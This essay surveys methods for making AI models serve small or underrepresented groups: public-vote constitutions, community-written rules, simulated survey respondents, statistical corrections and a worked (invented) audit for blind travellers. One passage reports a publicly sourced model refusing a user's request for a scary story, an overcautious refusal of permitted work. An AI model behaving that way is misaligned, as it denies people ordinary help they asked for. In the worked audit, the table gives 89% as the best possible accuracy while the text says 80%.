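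The two models were about equally good at maths and general knowledge. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for stereotypes, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Asking the public also added a principle that had no close equivalent in Anthropic's list. It favours responses that are accessible and flexible to people with disabilities. But the test doesn't measure whether disabled people find the answers useful, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow any specific principle.

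Some of the principles had effects that voters may not have intended. One favours the "least scary" response, and when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined, while the other model wrote one. The public's model also matched Americans' opinions slightly less well across all political leanings, probably because it refused to give an opinion more often. Participants had voted on abstract statements, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of a model's behaviour before they vote.

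### Why broad agreement can leave out a small group

To choose the rules, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. They then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying its support in the groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement needed a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of about 0.723 to make the final list, so one equally popular in both groups needed 85% support in each. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scored only 0.57 and failed, however large the first group was. This protects each opinion group from rules it dislikes.

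This scoring method doesn't help a small group get a rule adopted when other people have no view on it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 voters have been on parole, and all 10 want a chatbot to tell people on parole to call a lawyer before their parole officer. Of the other 990, 60% agree and 40% vote "Pass / Unsure" because they know nothing about parole. If support is the same in both opinion groups, it is 60.4% in each, so the score is 0.604², or 0.36, and the rule fails even though nobody voted against it.

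The 10 voters are also unlikely to form their own opinion group, because the method groups people by their votes on all the statements, and people who have been on parole may disagree about most of the statements. Even if they did form a group, they could only block other people's rules, not pass their own.

The disability principle probably passed because it is general enough for people without disabilities to support out of goodwill. They would have less reason to vote for a rule about describing the layout of hotel rooms. But even a general statement could fail. "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" was one of the researchers' opening examples, and it isn't in the final list.

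The researchers' choice of participants may have excluded some needs before voting began. After receiving poor submissions in a pilot, they admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They also chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their results don't show whether disabled people wanted different rules.

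### Rules from a community of former prisoners

A small community can avoid being outvoted by writing its own rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes how several communities did this, including the Second Life Project, a group for people returning from long prison sentences. According to the same organisation's *Community Model Library*, the group had asked Claude and ChatGPT for advice on returning to society and on what someone on life parole should do after a drink-driving charge. Both chatbots gave standard answers much like the parole department's.

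One of the group's rules is to always recommend legal help before contact with a parole officer, the rule that fails in the invented vote. Members also knew that therapists employed by parole departments can report conversations to parole agents, so advice to talk to a therapist, which sounds harmless to most people, could put someone on parole at risk. The Collective Intelligence Project says that panels of outside experts would have been unlikely to identify needs like these.

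The method has the model check each draft answer against the community's rules and revise it, without any retraining. The method uses group-aware consensus within the community, so a need that only a few members have can still be left out.

People didn't use the finished models much. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that someone using a personal chatbot can usually get what they need by explaining it. It recommends shared rules for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as software that helps a court manage its cases. By the same reasoning, if a prison's software chooses a prisoner's courses, a say in its rules would be worth more to him than a say in a chatbot's rules, because he can't prompt the software to choose differently.

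### Designing the test

In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide what counts as a good answer. They interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who help people repair harm without relying on punishment. Six then joined a group session and imagined how technology could help them mediate invented conflicts.

The researchers turned the practitioners' six principles into 12 questions for judging a model's answers. One is whether an answer avoids language that practitioners may see as violent, such as "punishment", "shame" and "should". Another is whether it helps practitioners notice their own biases. On a general test of helpfulness, an answer would be unlikely to lose points for using "should".

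The practitioners wanted help with tasks such as preparing agendas, reflecting on sessions and collecting statistics for funders. None of the tasks they listed had AI deal directly with the people in a conflict. A developer who hadn't asked them might have built a chatbot to mediate.

The researchers had not tested any models when they published the paper. They planned to give each prompt to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10 times and have annotators compare the answers. The results would show which model suits the practitioners, but not what prisoners or victims of crime want. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a similar way to test health chatbots, in which community members and experts create the categories and judgments together.

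### Can taking part make people too trusting?

People who help build a model of themselves may overestimate how well it represents them. Fell studied this with 12 people in the UK, in five steps:

1. Participants answered questions about their values, personality, home and attitudes.
2. GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description for an agent that would answer as that person.
3. In an online interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and compared the agent's answers to three questions about household energy with their own. If an answer was far off, Fell updated the description and tried again.
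4. Participants answered questions about five new situations and rated their agent, without seeing how it had answered the new questions.
5. The agents answered the same questions separately, and Fell compared the two sets of answers.

Of the 12 participants, 10 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell compared each agent's answers with its participant's, some agents' answers matched on almost everything and others' on almost nothing. The agents did best on questions that most people answered similarly, where knowing the individual mattered least.

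The errors also had a pattern. The agents never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did, and the agents expressed strong views more often. One question was whether electric cars should charge more slowly when little renewable power is available. Whenever an agent and the person it represented took opposite sides, the agent supported the idea and the person opposed it. People worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents wrote about benefits to the grid. No participant could see this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

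Fell suggests several reasons for the high ratings. Participants had mostly seen their agent succeed, since the interview gave them a chance to fix its failures. They may have mistaken general statements for personal ones, as people do with horoscopes, or valued the agent more because they had helped make it. Some preferred the agent's answers to their own. When one agent raised a concern its participant hadn't mentioned, the participant said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

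The study can't show that participation caused the trust, because nobody rated an agent they hadn't helped to design. People's views on unfamiliar topics also change, which may explain some mismatches but wouldn't easily explain why the disagreements about charging were all in the same direction.

Li and colleagues found no sign that talking to GPT-4 changed people's preferences. But in their study GPT-4 asked questions, while Fell's agents gave complete answers with reasons, which are more likely to change someone's mind. A developer can reduce this risk by recording people's own answers before showing them the model's. Fell also recommends telling people where nobody has tested their agent, or letting it act only where it has proved accurate.

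### What participation costs communities

The smaller a group is, the more often each member has to help. If 20 developers each want 150 participants from a community of 500 adults, each adult would have to take part six times on average. Developers could reduce this burden by sharing results, if participants agree, but companies may want to keep them private.

*Envisioning Communities* (2021) warns that participation can become exploitative without payment or a long-term relationship. Li and colleagues paid an average of $12 an hour. That may be reasonable for questions about magazine articles, but it seems low for advice drawn from 20 years in prison, for which a company might pay a consultant far more.

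The format of a consultation can exclude people the developer wants to hear from. Voting on dozens of written statements is hard for someone who reads with difficulty, and an hour-long video call may exhaust someone with a chronic illness. Developers can offer interpreters, simpler wording, pictures or shorter sessions, but these all take time and money.

Willing participants may also differ from the people they are supposed to represent. In Fell's study, 112 people answered a first survey, 72 were interested in continuing, and 36 invitations led to 12 participants. All 12 had already used AI tools. Spokespeople can differ even more, and are probably more confident than other members. They may be more useful for helping a developer find quieter members than for answering on their behalf.

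Even a representative group may have little power. People who can only choose between rules, for example, can't decide that they don't want the product at all. Huang and colleagues told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but the researchers decided which statements to remove and how many to keep. They acknowledge that their process gave the public no say in how a company is run. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed an OpenAI programme that funded 10 teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. They found that the teams shared mostly unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the tech industry.

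### Owning the data

A community that owns its data can refuse to share it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has digitised more than 30 years of recordings, including about 1,000 hours of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku builds its models only from material that people have agreed to contribute, and the contributors keep ownership. McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty* quotes Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona, who objected to colonizers taking the language away and then trying to "sell it back to us".

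Te Hiku protects its tools with licences based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. Anyone who wants to connect software to its language platform must sign a binding agreement (Kukutai, 2024). The licence bans surveillance, mining Māori data and using the platform to build collections of Māori text or speech. A person who votes on a company's rules has no comparable way to stop the company.

Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that the speech recognition Te Hiku built under this control is 92% accurate and outperforms similar attempts by large tech companies. Accurate transcription lets Māori speakers use software in their own language, but it doesn't show that a model's responses match what they want.

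Few communities could afford to do the same. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, lists $15 million in funding among Te Hiku's achievements, and a community with 5,000 speakers may have neither the money nor the recordings. Te Hiku is trying to reduce this cost for others through Papa Reo, a seven-year project funded by the New Zealand government. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* says the project will let smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools and keep control of their data.

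If a community that owns its recordings keeps them out of the training data for general chatbots, those chatbots may continue to serve its members badly. Members might disagree about whether to accept this, so the community still needs a fair way to decide.

### Could simulation spare people the burden?

Participation is hardest to justify when it hurts the participants. A refugee may not want to describe an escape to another researcher, and a former prisoner may not want to relive time in isolation. If a model could predict their answers accurately, asking them would cause needless distress. Simulated people also don't get tired, and researchers don't need a prison's permission to question them.

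Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, asked 19 qualitative researchers in the United States what they thought of this idea. Each researcher put some of the interview questions from an earlier study to GPT-4 Turbo, which played a participant. At first, many were surprised by how closely its answers resembled those of real people. For example, the model described the same lack of control over daily routines in care homes that older adults had described to one researcher.

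After asking more questions, the researchers noticed differences between the model's answers and those of real people. One question implied that apps tell ride-share drivers little about their work. Some drivers replied that they got all the information they needed, but the model tended to accept a question's assumptions. This is a serious weakness for studying scarce experiences, because an outsider's questions are likely to contain mistakes that only an insider would notice.

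People also reveal more as they come to trust a researcher. Occupational therapists first told one researcher that they avoid separating people with dementia from other residents, but on the fourth day they admitted that they often separate them. The researcher thought a model would give only the first, textbook answer. Another researcher, who worked with deaf people, feared that replacing deaf participants with a model would damage trust among communities already wary of being misrepresented.

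Some of the researchers thought simulation could be useful for studying sensitive topics or dangerous groups, such as people who organise hatred online. Others doubted that a model could portray the experiences of refugees or of people exploring their gender identity at work. They were more open to testing interview questions on models, which could spare real participants some badly worded ones, though one warned that the model's answers might steer a project in the wrong direction.

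The researchers weren't neutral judges, since they conduct interviews professionally and knew which answers came from the model. GPT-4 Turbo is also much weaker than current models, and a developer could instruct a newer one to challenge questions more often. Asking real people doesn't guarantee a better sample. One of the researchers realised that recruiting through social media had probably missed people who are rarely online, who are also missing from a model's training data.

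Researchers would need to ask the people concerned even if they had a better model. Someone has to check that the model's answers are accurate, and there are few existing answers to compare them with when people's experiences are scarce in training data. Researchers can reduce the burden on participants by reading what people have already chosen to publish, testing their questions first and letting participants skip any topic.

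People should also be able to decide for themselves whether a conversation is worth the distress. One of the researchers, who studies activism, didn't want to hear a computer say that trans lives matter and said, "I wanna be heard." Simulating people to protect them from distress also takes away their chance to speak.

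## How can developers find out that a model has guessed wrong?

People whose lives are scarce in training data often can't correct a model's mistakes, so developers have to look for the mistakes themselves. How much they can find depends on how many members of the group have answered their questions. Without any answers, developers can find signs that a guess is unreliable but can't confirm that it is right. A few dozen answers can expose large errors, and with a few hundred, developers may not need to simulate the group at all.

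### Checks that need no human answers

A developer can reword a question and see whether the model's answer changes. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had two models each answer a national media survey as roughly 8,000 invented Koreans. One question called short videos a "short-form OTT service", although Koreans mostly use "OTT" for subscription streaming such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced the term with the names of services such as TikTok, the share of simulated people who watched short videos rose from 32% to 77% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 53% to 81% with the Korean model EXAONE. In a separate test, putting the questions in random order raised Gemini's figure from 33% to 60%.

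A figure that changes this much is not a reliable estimate. But the test can't show that models are more sensitive to wording than people are, because nobody gave both versions to real Koreans, and the term might have confused them too.

Developers can also change a group label and check answers that it shouldn't affect. If adding "blind" to a description changes a simulated person's favourite music or views on tax, the model is probably relying on a stereotype. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared how much group membership explains the variation in real and simulated answers. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in a model's simulated answers. Larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

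A large effect can be accurate, though. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a workplace questionnaire as real Lithuanian employees, then changed one detail in each employee's description. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46, while switching gender moved them by only 0.06. Without the real figures, a developer has to judge which answers a detail should affect, and a developer from outside the group may judge badly.

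A developer can also check whether a model expresses uncertainty when it should. The simplest way is to ask questions that nobody could answer from the description, such as whether a particular blind woman prefers window seats, and count how often the model responds that it can't tell. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) describes a chatbot that could use only figures retrieved from a survey of 946 Floridians about Hurricane Milton. A user asked whether people who had been through several hurricanes start preparing earlier. The retrieved figures covered each subject separately but not together, so the chatbot declined to answer. The paper reports only three exchanges, so it shows that a developer can build in this kind of caution but not how reliably it works.

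### Why a steady, confident answer can still be wrong

Gemini's estimates of how many Koreans use streaming services hardly changed between tests. The estimates were 64.1% and 63.5% in two identical runs, and 62.7% with the questions in random order. In the real survey, 89.2% of respondents used streaming services.

A model that answers more consistently can still be less accurate. When Kim and Cho had each simulated person answer repeatedly, random variation accounted for about 16% of the differences in Gemini's answers and 66% in EXAONE's. Yet Gemini's overall estimates were off by 17.0 percentage points on average, compared with 13.8 for EXAONE. Averaging repeated answers removes the random variation but leaves any mistakes the model learned in training, because the answers share them. Several models can also agree with each other because they share mistakes, since developers train them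 on much of the same text.

A model's stated confidence has the same weakness, since it comes from the same training. To find out whether "90% sure" is accurate, a developer has to collect predictions made with that confidence and count how many were right. The overall figure can be good even when predictions about a small group are poor, so the developer has to count those predictions separately.

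For these reasons, *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) lets checks like these count only against a simulation. Under this scheme, a company can trust a simulation only after comparing its answers with real people's answers to the question the company cares about.

Wang, Guo and McCarty tested whether a model can identify whose answers are missing. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which groups would be most underrepresented in a survey after a hurricane, then compared its ranking with the Florida sample. In the table, rank 1 is the most underrepresented group.

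| Group | Share of sample | Share of Florida adults | Model's rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 10.8% | 26.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Income over $150,000 | 10.5% | 15.0% | 8 | 2 |
| Asian | 3.5% | 3.0% | 6 | 3 |
| Black | 17.0% | 16.0% | 1 | 4 |
| Renters | 34.1% | 33.0% | 4 | 5 |
| Income under $35,000 | 27.6% | 24.0% | 3 | 6 |
| White, not Hispanic | 66.7% | 52.0% | 7 | 7 |
| Disabled | 29.1% | 14.0% | 5 | 8 |

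The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 74, so the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 74}{8\,(8^2-1)} \approx 0.12$$

where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The model ranked disabled people fifth, but they were the most overrepresented group of all.

Eight groups are too few to measure such a correlation precisely. The researchers also counted anyone who reported a health difficulty as disabled, which is probably broader than the Census definition. And the model based its ranking on published disaster research, while this survey recruited people through an online panel. Who is missing depends on how researchers recruit, so developers have good reason not to rely on such rankings and can find out who is missing only by counting who took part.

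### How many people does a developer need to ask?

For a simple random sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share who give a particular answer. The margin is widest when $p$ is near one half. It is then about 15 percentage points with 43 people, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400, so halving the margin takes four times as many people.

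Suppose a model predicts that 75% of blind travellers would choose a hotel with a view over one with a simpler layout. If only 50% of 43 blind people choose it, the gap of 25 points is well outside the margin of error, and the model is almost certainly wrong. If 65% choose it, the gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. A small sample is therefore good for catching the large errors that matter most, but it can't show that a model is accurate to within a few points.

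Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one equally precisely. With 100 blind and 100 sighted participants, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points. Margins are slightly smaller for very small communities, because a sample of the same size covers more of the population. In a language community of 500 adults, a random sample of 100 has a margin of about 9 points instead of 10.

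These figures assume that everyone in the group was equally likely to take part, which is rarely true of blind people and even more rarely of prisoners. A survey of 400 people recruited only through a travel club will give a precise estimate of what the club's members want, which may differ from what the whole group wants. Recruiting 100 people through several different routes is often better.

### What a small sample can reveal

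The most basic test is whether the model predicts people's answers better than the average answer to each question does, since most answers lie near that average. For choices between options, the developer can use the most common answer instead of the average. The developer should calculate the average from half of the participants and test both predictions on the other half, so that neither has an unfair advantage.

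Many models fail this test or a slightly harder version of it. Chen and colleagues compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On questions about American social attitudes, the models at best matched the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's Lithuanian study, the best of the 37 models scored 0.81 for overall similarity to people's answers, while a statistical method fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82. The table and the statistical method both required a fair amount of human data, so a model could still be the best option where no such data exist.

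Randomly swapping predictions between people shows whether a model's predictions contain information about individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer plan A and the model predicts A for 70 people. If it picked the right 70, its accuracy is 100%, and swapping would lower this to about 58%. If it picked 70 at random, its accuracy is about 58% before and after the swap. In both cases, it predicts the overall split correctly. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out that a simulation can reproduce a population's average after such a swap while containing no information about its members.

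Developers can also pair one person's survey answers with another person's demographic record, to check which of the two a model's predictions follow. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, did this with 11 models, using real Americans' earlier survey answers. The actual share of people who owned stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account was 45 points higher among those earning at least $100,000 than among those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the typical model's answers, the gap was 51 points when people were grouped by the income in the swapped record, and 2 points when they were grouped by their real income.

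Following the label is partly reasonable, since the models had no way to detect that it was false. But a statistical predictor given the same mismatched records made more use of people's own answers, and reproduced 27% of the real differences between groups, compared with 12% for the typical model. Developers often test a simulation by checking whether it reproduces known group differences, and a model can pass much of that test by following the label.

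A developer can find out whose view of a group a model has learned by asking members a question, asking outsiders to guess the members' answers, and seeing which set the model's answers resemble more. Role-play may have affected the earlier experiment of this kind. Asking members to explain to a stranger what people like them tend to want can reduce that problem, because this task is closer to what the outsiders and the model are doing.

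Questions on which members and outsiders disagree are the most useful. If 30% of blind people want a sighted companion, outsiders guess 80% and the model says 72%, the model is 84% of the way from the members' answer to the outsiders' guess:

$$\frac{72-30}{80-30} = 0.84$$

If members and outsiders give the same answer, the question can't show whose view the model has learned.

Finally, asking the same people again a few weeks later shows how much of their behaviour a model could possibly predict. Suppose each person has a settled preference between two options and picks it with probability $q$ each time. The chance of picking the same option twice is

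$$r = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Even a perfect model would be right only with probability $q$, which was about 85% in the study of life stories. Without a retest, a developer might blame the model for the other 15%. Real changes of mind also lower $r$, so the gap between the two tests should be short, but long enough that people don't just repeat answers they remember.

### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

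A developer who has a few real answers and many simulated ones can combine them statistically. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a large group would say yes to a question. The developer asks 100 members of the group, and 50% say yes, but the model had predicted 68% for those same 100 people. That prediction was 18 points too high, so the developer subtracts 18 points from the prediction for the whole group and gets an estimate of 52%.

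Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a more general version:

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar m_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar y - \lambda\,\bar m_{\text{asked}}\right)$$

Here $\bar m_{\text{all}}$ is the model's average prediction for everybody else, $\bar m_{\text{asked}}$ is its average prediction for the people who were asked, and $\bar y$ is the average of their real answers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the simulation counts. A weight of 1 gives the 52% in the example, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulation and gives $\bar y$, which is 50%.

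The researchers tested this with 100 real answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Uncorrected simulations missed the true average by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With the best weights, the error fell to between 3% and 5%. But those weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so most of the improvement came from the 100 real answers. At best, adding the simulation made the estimate as precise as one from 114 real answers. Giving the simulation full weight made the estimates less precise than using the real answers alone.

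Krsteski and colleagues suggest dropping the simulation once it no longer makes the estimate more precise. When the simulated group is very large and the weight is ideal, the gain in effective sample size is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} - 1$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's real answers. A correlation of 0.35 gives the 14% gain, and a correlation of 0.2 gives only 4%. If swapping predictions between people doesn't lower their accuracy, the correlation is about zero and the simulation adds nothing. Real answers can remove a model's average error, but they can't supply the missing knowledge of individuals.

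A correction can also make a good simulation worse. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 74 real respondents to correct several simulations of a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation. On average, the people surveyed rated the accuracy of false claims at 2.04 out of 4. The correction improved one simulation's average, from 1.77 to 2.12, but worsened another's, from 2.02 to 2.11. The corrected averages were all close to 2.1, presumably because the 74 people rated false claims slightly higher than the other respondents did.

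All of these methods assume that the people who answer resemble those who don't, at least once the developer adjusts for known characteristics. Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which the answers people would give affected whether they responded, as when people who dread travelling ignore a survey about travel. After correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Adding more simulated people or more volunteers of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

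### When real answers work better alone

Kim and Cho measured how much real data it takes to make a simulation unnecessary. They estimated how common eight digital habits, such as using generative AI, were in 14 groups defined by age and sex. Before correction, the simulations were off by an average of 18.3 points with Gemini and 15.1 points with EXAONE. Assuming every group matched the national average produced a smaller error of 11.6 points.

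The researchers then used real answers to correct the simulations, and compared the corrected simulations with two estimates that used only those answers. One estimate took each group's percentage directly, and the other adjusted it towards the general trend across ages and sexes. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Real respondents | Corrected Gemini | Corrected EXAONE | Real answers, direct | Real answers, adjusted to trend |
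|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| About 250 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| About 430 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| About 860 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| About 1,730 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 2,598 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Direct estimates began to outperform the simulations at roughly 430 to 1,730 responses (about 30 to 125 people in each group), depending on the model. Estimates adjusted to the trend did so earlier, at about 250 to 860 responses. With fewer responses, the simulations were better by at most 2.3 points.

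Going by these figures, a simulation of a single small group seems to stop being useful once a few dozen to about a hundred members have answered. The number will vary, because digital habits in Korea change quickly and may be unusually hard for a model to predict. Use of generative AI rose from 13.7% to 31.6% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. When Kim and Cho applied the 2024 correction to a simulation of 2025, the errors were 12.0 and 13.1 points, while reusing the 2024 survey results gave an error of 6.7 points.

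The case for simulation is stronger when no member of a group has answered. When Kim and Cho withheld all the real answers from one group at a time, the corrected simulations were off by 6.2 and 5.7 points, compared with 8.6 for a projection from the other groups' real answers. Leaving out teenagers, for whom the comparison was flawed, removed Gemini's advantage but not EXAONE's. The test was also a fairly easy one, because the data include the age groups on either side of women in their fifties, for example, but may include no similar groups for blind travellers or prisoners.

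### Errors that an overall figure hides

A correction that improves a model's overall estimate can make its estimate for one group worse. If a model's estimate is 20 points too high for men and exactly right for women, and there are equal numbers of each, the overall estimate is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from both estimates corrects the overall estimate and halves the error for men, but makes the estimate for women 10 points too low.

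Something similar happened when Krsteski and colleagues applied an overall correction to a simulation of what Americans eat. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. It also fell for the other five groups they checked, which were based on race and income. A group that makes up 1% of the population has almost no influence on an overall correction, so whether it benefits is largely luck. Such a group needs a correction based on its own members' answers.

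Errors can also cancel out completely. Wang and colleagues removed some answers from the Florida hurricane survey and had a model fill them in. With one method, the average error was zero, but the model's answers were on average 0.34 points too high, on a five-point scale, for 47 people with at most one disadvantage, such as a low income or a disability, and 0.41 points too low for 39 people with two or more. Anyone planning disaster relief would care most about the error for people with two or more disadvantages.

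Small groups are also harder to check. Choi and colleagues trained a model on their 74 respondents and measured how well it reproduced the relationship between people's characteristics and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. Agreement with the real pattern was 0.85 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.40 among conservatives. The 95% interval for conservatives ran from 0.00 to 0.65, so the drop is probably real but its size is very uncertain. If the 74 people were typical of the survey, only about 11 were conservatives.

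Checking one question at a time can miss errors in how answers combine. Suppose half of a group travel alone and want a hotel near a station, while the other half travel with friends and want somewhere quiet. A simulation could have all the lone travellers wanting quiet hotels and all the others wanting hotels near a station. It would match the group's 50–50 split on both questions, but none of its travellers would have the same pair of answers as a real one.

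Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this problem in two American surveys. They compared each real person's full set of answers to 100 questions with those of the most similar simulated person and the most similar other real person. For each comparison, they found the distance that 95% of people fall within, then divided the distance for simulated people by the distance for real people. A result of 1 means the simulation covers the range of real people as well as another sample of real people would.

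| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's answers corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately in the real proportions | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical method that also links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Before correction, every model did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that ignores connections between a person's answers. Correcting each question's answer distribution helped, but the models still did worse than the statistical method that links pairs of questions. The comparison favours the statistical methods because the researchers fitted and tested them on the same people. The six models were also fairly small or cheap. Using stronger models and longer answer histories sometimes worked as well as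 drawing answers separately, but never as well as linking pairs of questions.

This matters whenever someone has to live with several choices together, as with a trip or a care plan. A developer can test for it by asking members to judge complete plans instead of one feature at a time.

### Complaints, audits and questions after release

Once people are using a model, their complaints can reveal errors that no test covered, but a small group's problems are easy to miss in the total. Suppose 2,000 of a million users are blind, and a travel assistant gives bad plans to 40% of them and to 2% of everyone else. If 1% of the people with bad plans complain, the developer receives about 8 complaints from blind users and 200 from others. Blind users complain at 20 times the rate of other users but account for only about 4% of complaints. The developer would see this difference only if some users chose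 to say that they were blind.

A lack of complaints is even harder to interpret, because people may not notice a mistake, may have given up on the product or, like many prisoners, may have no way to complain. Developers should therefore treat complaints as leads to investigate, not as a measure of how often a model is wrong.

Member-led audits can find errors that users would not report. Members of the group choose the tasks, decide what counts as a serious mistake and judge the answers. They will find more failures if they deliberately look for them, but to learn how common failures are, they also need to judge a random sample of ordinary answers. If they find no serious mistakes in 100 random answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.97¹⁰⁰). A 3% rate may be far too high for advice on medication or parole.

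In a live conversation, a model can often avoid a wrong guess by asking. A question is worth its cost when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the guess is right, $L$ is the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ is the cost of answering. If a bad hotel would waste two hours and a question takes 30 seconds, the model should ask unless its chance of being wrong is below 0.4%. For someone who needs five minutes to type a reply, the threshold rises to about 4%. Developers should base $p$ on tests with the group concerned, because a model's accuracy for most users can make it far too willing to guess about the rest.

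Developers can test whether a model asks clarifying questions at the right times by giving it two sets of requests, one missing details that would change the answer and one with everything the model needs. A good assistant asks about the missing details in the first set and responds to the second without asking questions. When a model acts for someone who can't be reached, it can choose the option that is easiest to undo, such as a hotel with free cancellation.

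### A worked audit for blind travellers

Suppose a company wants to know whether its travel assistant can predict what blind people want from a trip. All the results below are invented.

1. Ten blind travellers help write 30 pairs of travel plans. Some pairs differ in things that outsiders expect to matter, such as scenery, and others in things that the travellers raised, such as how hotel staff treat guests' belongings.
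2. The company recruits 200 other blind people through charities, social clubs, phone calls and word of mouth, and pays them. It records how each person was recruited, so that it can check whether the answers differ by route.
3. Each participant writes or dictates a short description of themselves. The model predicts their choices from it, and the company stores the predictions before anyone answers.
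4. Participants choose between the plans using a screen reader, Braille or the telephone. Sixty of them choose again three weeks later.
5. The company uses the first 100 people to find the most common choice in each pair, and tests all the predictions on the other 100.

| Prediction | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Model's predictions, swapped between people | 61% |
| Model's predictions | 63% |
| Most common choice among the first 100 people | 68% |
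| Best possible, estimated from the retest | 89% |

People repeated 80% of their choices, so the best possible accuracy is 80%. Swapping the descriptions lowered the model's accuracy by only two points, so it learned little from them. The model was also less accurate than always predicting the most common choice, which means it was wrong about what blind travellers typically want.

The company then looks at individual pairs, using all 200 people's answers, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. In one pair, the model predicted that 75% would choose a hotel with a sea view over one where staff describe the room and leave belongings in place, but only 35% did. With 30 pairs, one or two would probably fall outside the margin by chance even if the model were perfect, but chance would hardly ever produce a gap of 40 points.

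Telling the model that most blind travellers prefer the second hotel would make it guess right more often, but it would still be wrong about the 35% who want the view. The company instead has the assistant ask users what has caused them trouble in hotels before. It tests this on 100 new blind participants, who each receive one plan made with the question and one made without it, in random order. If 64 prefer the plan made with the question, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the question almost certainly helps. The company then adds the question for all users, since sighted people have trouble in hotels too, and repeats the audit whenever it changes the model.
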